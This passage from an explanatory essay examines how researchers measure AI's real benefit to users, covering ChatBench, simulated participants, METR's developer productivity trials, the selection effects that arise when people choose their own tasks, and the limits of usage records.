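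Human participants also make results harder to reproduce, because they differ in ability and effort. Kulveit and colleagues say researchers need to measure skill at working with AI in particular. They recommend larger samples and designs that compare each person with themselves. ChatBench's answer-first condition is one such design, and answering first seems to have distorted the results only a little. Average accuracy with GPT-4o was the same in both conditions, and with Llama it was about 3 points higher when people answered first.

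These methods help, but they can't make a team test as precise as a benchmark. With 600 independent answers per model, as in the medical trial, the scores of two equally good models could easily differ by 5 points by chance. Reliably detecting a true difference of 2 points would take nearly 10,000 answers per model. Team tests of ordinary size can therefore show whether a model helps people at all, or whether one model helps much more than another, but they can't rank a dozen nearly equal models.

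*CentaurEval* (2025), a coding benchmark for people and AI, requires tasks that current coding agents can't complete alone and that are inefficient to do by hand. This makes the benefit of collaboration easier to see, but it also favors the pair, so the results can't show how often a person and an AI together do better than either would alone in ordinary programming. Tasks also have to be replaced once a new model can complete them alone.

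### Simulated users

Replacing participants with a language model would reduce the cost and the delay. Chang and colleagues built a simulator of participants from GPT-4o. It received a question, wrote a first message to the chatbot, and then either continued the conversation or gave a final answer. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on real conversations about 237 of the questions and tested it on the other 159.

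| Method of predicting user-AI accuracy | Correlation, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama | Average error, GPT-4o | Average error, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter-only test, no user | 0.30 | 0.21 | 31 points | 40 points |
| Free-text test, no user | 0.49 | 0.61 | 20 points | 20 points |
| Simulator before fine-tuning | 0.41 | 0.39 | 19 points | 23 points |
| Simulator after fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.65 | 15 points | 17 points |

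Fine-tuning the simulator raised its correlation with real results by 22 points for GPT-4o and 26 for Llama. Before fine-tuning, the simulator's correlation was lower than that of a free-text test with no user. After fine-tuning, it was higher than the free-text test's by 14 points for GPT-4o but only 4 for Llama. The average error also fell, but a typical prediction for a single question was still off by 15 to 17 percentage points.

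Before fine-tuning, the simulator's main fault was that it made too few human mistakes. It predicted perfect accuracy on far more questions than people achieved. Bean and colleagues had the same problem when they replaced their participants with GPT-4o, which they told to act as a patient without medical knowledge. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, nearly twice as often as real people. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. How often they named a relevant condition in a given scenario was unrelated to how often real participants did.

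Bean and colleagues gave their simulator instructions but didn't train it, so training on real patients' conversations might have improved it. Chang and colleagues' ChatBench suggests that such training works, at least for new questions in the same subjects, with the same two chatbots and the same kind of participant. They didn't test whether the simulator can predict results for a chatbot that wasn't in its training data, which a developer with a new model would need. Kulveit and colleagues warn that simulators tend to leave out fatigue, emotion and much of the variety among real users, and would use them only for early screening.

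Both simulators also leave out the decision whether to use a chatbot at all. They start a conversation because they are instructed to, whereas a real person might search the web, ring a doctor or do the sum on paper. Training a simulator on these studies' conversations couldn't teach it when people would choose these alternatives, because the participants had to use the chatbot.

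## Studies in which people choose their own tasks

In a field study, people do their own work in roughly their usual way while researchers record the results. If participants can also decide when to use a model, the study includes the deployment decision, which experiments with assigned tasks leave out. The business owner who writes better thank-you notes but worse price quotes with the model could write the quotes without it, and researchers would record whether she did.

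In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group realistic business tasks, with or without access to GPT-4. On 18 tasks that the researchers picked as within GPT-4's abilities, consultants with access completed 12% more tasks and worked 25% faster than those without. On a task that the researchers picked as beyond its abilities, consultants with access were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer. Whether GPT-4 helped therefore depended on the task. But because the researchers chose the tasks, the experiment couldn't show how often consultants would use GPT-4 for tasks beyond its abilities in their ordinary work.

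### Using a model and being allowed to use it

Suppose the business owner has ten jobs that each take her an hour. The model would save her 30 minutes on each of four jobs but add 10 minutes to each of the other six, because she would have to repair its work.

| Jobs she gives the model | Change in time on those jobs | Change in time on all ten jobs |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | −10% | −10% |
| The four it speeds up | −50% | −20% |
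| The six it slows down | +17% | +10% |

The first row gives the effect of using the model on a random job, an average saving of 10%. An experiment that picked her jobs at random and made her use the model would measure this effect. The middle column gives the effect on the jobs she chooses for it, which records of her sessions would reflect. The last column gives the effect of being allowed to use the model, which she needs to know to decide whether to pay for it. This equals the effect on the chosen jobs multiplied by their share of her time, so in the second row it is 50% × 40% = 20%.

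People who can choose when to use a model may benefit more than if they used it for every task, because they can avoid using it where it does harm. For the same reason, having the choice shouldn't slow them down if they judge well. If it does, they are either using the model for the wrong tasks or getting something other than speed from it.

### Experienced developers and the tools of early 2025

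METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, ran a trial that measured the effect of allowing software developers to use AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 open-source developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then allowed or forbade AI on each task at random, with equal probability. When AI was allowed, the developer could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

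The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. They forecast that using AI would reduce the time a task took by 24%, so a task that took 100 minutes without AI would take 76 minutes with AI allowed. After the study, they believed that AI had reduced the time by 20%, to 80 minutes. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, or 119 minutes. Outside experts' predictions were less accurate than the developers', with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning experts 38%.

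Becker and colleagues point out that developers who were free to ignore AI shouldn't have lost time by having access to it. But the developers used AI on about 84% of the AI-allowed tasks for which the researchers had labelled screen recordings. If the whole slowdown came from tasks where they used AI, a rough calculation suggests that AI slowed them by about 23% on those tasks.

The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. But they misjudged how AI would change those times, and the researchers saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of using Cursor. A likely reason is that nobody does the same task twice, so a developer who finishes in two hours with AI never finds out that it would have taken 1 hour and 40 minutes without it. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment,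 people saw immediately whether the AI had solved each problem, and their estimates improved.

Developers may have used AI heavily for other reasons. Some said the work took less effort with it, so they might have accepted a slower pace in return. That would justify their choice but not their belief that they had saved time. Several said that taking part in the experiment had sometimes led them to overuse AI, although the researchers found no clear link between this and the size of the slowdown.

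The setting was also a hard one for AI. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers knew many things about them that nobody had written down. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions and spent time reading and testing many of those they rejected. The slowdown seemed larger on tasks they already knew well. Becker and colleagues warn that their result doesn't show that AI slows down most developers, or that later tools would slow down these ones. The 19% slowdown is now out of date as a measure of what AI can do for programmers. The developers' misjudgement may persist, because even with a better tool they can't see how long a task would have taken without it.

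### Tasks that developers held back

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and explain why they consider the trial's results unreliable.

| Group | Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
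|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so neither result establishes that AI saved time. The change among the returning developers suggests that AI had become more useful to them, but six of the original 16 did not return.

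The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them than before said they wouldn't want to do half their work without it, which made recruitment harder. Of those METR surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take him 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

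This is a selection effect, because the tasks were missing for a reason related to the result. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI makes six of them 5% faster and the other four 60% faster.

| Tasks the developer submits | Average saving the trial would find |
|---|---|
| All ten | (6 × 5% + 4 × 60%) / 10 = 27% |
| Eight, holding back two of the four | (6 × 5% + 2 × 60%) / 8 = 19% |
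| Six, holding back all four | 5% |

In the last row, the trial could show a 5% saving for someone who saves 27%, even with perfectly random assignment of the six tasks and timing accurate to the second. A larger sample wouldn't fix this if everyone kept the same kind of task out of the trial.

METR's trial may be less distorted than that. The 30% to 50% is a share of developers, not of tasks, and METR thinks that selection affected only a minority of developers and a minority of tasks. If four in ten developers held back two of their four best tasks and the others submitted everything, the trial would find an average saving of 24% instead of 27%. But this calculation leaves out the developers who refused to take part, who may gain the most from AI.

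METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the true benefit. That is right only if developers can tell which tasks AI speeds up most. If they held back tasks on which AI merely felt fast, those tasks might have shown no larger savings than the rest. The first trial gives reason to doubt developers' judgement, since they were wrong even about whether AI saved time on average. Still, developers would find it hard to mistake a 20-hour task for a 2-hour one, so their judgement is probably most reliable where the savings are largest. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

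There were smaller problems too. Some developers did unrelated work while an agent was running, which made it hard for them to report how long the original task had taken. One developer completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. Others said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, so tasks that took the same time might not have been done equally well.

### Other ways to run the experiment

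METR lists six ways to continue the research. The table combines its comments with some further drawbacks.

| Approach | What it improves | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay | More people follow the rules | Low cost, and perhaps the normal rhythm of work |
| Records of ordinary use | Large amounts of data on real work | A comparison with work done without AI |
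| Questionnaires | Cheap, and can ask about the value of the work | A measurement independent of what people believe |
| The same fixed task for everyone | Nobody can hold back tasks | The choice of task |
| Tests of AI agents working alone | Researchers can repeat them without recruiting anyone | The user |
| Random assignment of developers instead of tasks | Less reason to hold back particular tasks | Precision, and more of the keenest AI users may refuse to take part |

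METR's research list shows no further trial with developers' own tasks between the February update and the end of August 2026. In November, METR published a pilot of the fixed-task approach, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), in which researchers randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

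Nobody in the pilot had to work without AI, which removes the main reason for refusing to take part. But comparing two models doesn't show how much either helps relative to working without AI, and using one fixed task doesn't show which tasks people would choose.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers about the benefits of AI between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may have been unusually interested in AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. The survey is better evidence of people's beliefs about AI than of its actual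 effect on their work.

### When AI changes which work gets done

The survey's gap between speed and value can arise even if everyone answers accurately, because people do more of the kinds of work that a model makes quick, including jobs they would never have started without AI. In the examples so far, the list of jobs was fixed, and only the choice of which ones go to the model varied.

In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR (2026) uses the example of an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day on documents and half on changes to code. A document takes an hour. A code change used to take five hours and now takes one. She therefore still produces 4 documents a day, but her code changes rise from 0.8 to 4.

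| Question | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster could she do her old day's work? | 8 hours / 4.8 hours | 67% |
| How much more valuable is her work now? | √(4 × 4) / √(4 × 0.8) | 124% |
| How much longer would her new day's work have taken before? | 24 hours / 8 hours | 200% |

The middle answer depends on how much she values each kind of work. METR assumes here that the value of a day's work is the square root of the number of documents times the number of code changes, so she needs some of both. In *Formal Uplift* (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill treat the general case as choosing how many of each task to do in a limited time to get the most value.

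Under certain assumptions, the uplift in value always lies between the other two figures. The figure for old tasks is too low because it leaves out the benefit of switching to work that AI has made quick, and the figure for new tasks is too high because nobody would have spent 24 hours on that mix of work before. But one of the assumptions is that people know how much AI speeds up each task. METR acknowledges that the order of the three figures can change if people don't know this, and its first trial suggests that they often misjudge the speedup.

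Large studies of programmers also find that more output at one step needn't mean more finished work, which a field study that counted only lines of code would miss. According to IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*, researchers from MIT and the University of Pennsylvania studied more than 100,000 developers. Agents that work alongside the developer increased lines of code by 741% but software releases by only 20%, which the researchers blamed on human bottlenecks. A Harvard study by Chen and Stratton, described in TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, found 30% more code but no statistically significant increase in completed software. The average review took about ten and a half days instead of seven.

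### What usage records can show

Records of ordinary use don't require persuading people to work without AI, and they cover far more people than any trial. But they include only work that users already thought suitable for the AI, as Kulveit and colleagues note about the longest successful tasks in the Anthropic Economic Index.

Suppose the business owner has 100 jobs and gives the model 40, of which 36 go well. Her records show a success rate of 90% but contain nothing about the other 60 jobs. If the model would have failed at all of those, its success rate on her whole workload would be 36%, and if it would have succeeded at all of them, 96%. Records from a million similar users wouldn't narrow this range, because they would also omit the tasks that nobody tried with the model.

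The 90% is still useful to someone who chooses tasks as she does and corrects the model's work equally well, but it is a poor forecast for a colleague who plans to give the model every task. Evidence about task length is limited in the same way. One successful ten-hour task shows that a person and a model can complete such a task, but not that most ten-hour tasks would succeed. If the records contain no twenty-hour tasks, the model may be unable to do them, or people may not have tried.

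Another weakness of estimates of time saved is that the records don't show how long the work would have taken without AI. In an exploratory study, METR (2026) had a language model estimate this for 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR staff in January 2026. The estimated times were about 1.5 to 13 times as long as the time people actually spent, depending on the person.

METR treats these factors as rough upper limits on the true gain. The language model usually estimated longer times than people did for the same work. Staff also used Claude Code for things they wouldn't otherwise have done, including 3.5 of the 8 code changes that one person reviewed. They did other work as well, which lowers the overall gain. Someone who works four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings gets only 2.5 times as much done overall.

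The way researchers group tasks can hide the same kind of selection. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) used Claude conversations to estimate that the chatbot raises productivity by about 17%. According to METR's article on task substitution, people regularly used Claude for about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and it cut the time those tasks took by an estimated 80%, making the work five times as fast. The productivity estimate is therefore 0.11 × ln 5 = 0.177.

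METR objects that each of these "tasks" is a broad category, such as translating written material. A translator might give Claude the routine paragraphs, which it does five times as fast, and translate the difficult ones herself. The records would then show Claude speeding up the whole category fivefold, although much of the work never went to Claude. METR therefore thinks 17% is probably too high. The argument is convincing, but no one can tell from the records how much too high the figure is, because they don't include the work people did without Claude.

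### A proposal for larger trials

Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, propose large-scale trials with close observation of how people use AI. Their project, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), is based at Virginia State University and focuses on what they call "user entropy", the variety in how people phrase requests, adapt their work and interpret answers. FRAME would measure this variety, which benchmarks usually treat as noise to remove.

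In FRAME's testing sandbox, large panels of remote participants would use commercial AI systems in realistic scenarios and describe how they used, repurposed or abandoned them. A separate metrics hub would turn the results into regular indicators of how useful a system is, where it causes extra work and how well it handles varied use. Sponsors would pay for shared trials, so an organisation could learn about conditions like its own without building a test or revealing its data.

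Recording when people give up on a tool would capture part of the decision about where to use it, which ChatBench and the medical trial excluded by making participants use a chatbot. But FRAME's participants would still start from scenarios written by someone else, with safer substitutes for high-stakes tasks, so FRAME wouldn't show which of their own tasks they would never have given to the tool. Participants' descriptions would also need to be checked against what they did, since developers in METR's study sincerely reported time savings that hadn't happened.

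A large trial could cover the missing tasks by asking participants to list their own tasks and say which ones they would give to the model. The researchers would then overrule a random tenth of these choices, including both tasks people wanted to keep and tasks they wanted to hand over. From the tasks people had wanted to keep, the researchers would learn how the model performs on work that never appears in usage records. They could then use the participants' choices and the trial's results to estimate all three effects in the business owner's table.

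Participants would also have less reason to hold back tasks than in METR's trials, where AI was forbidden on about half of the tasks. If a task takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without, a 50% chance of having to do it without AI adds 9 hours to the expected time, while a 10% chance adds 1.8 hours. But few choices would be overruled, so the trial would need many more participants to measure the effects precisely.
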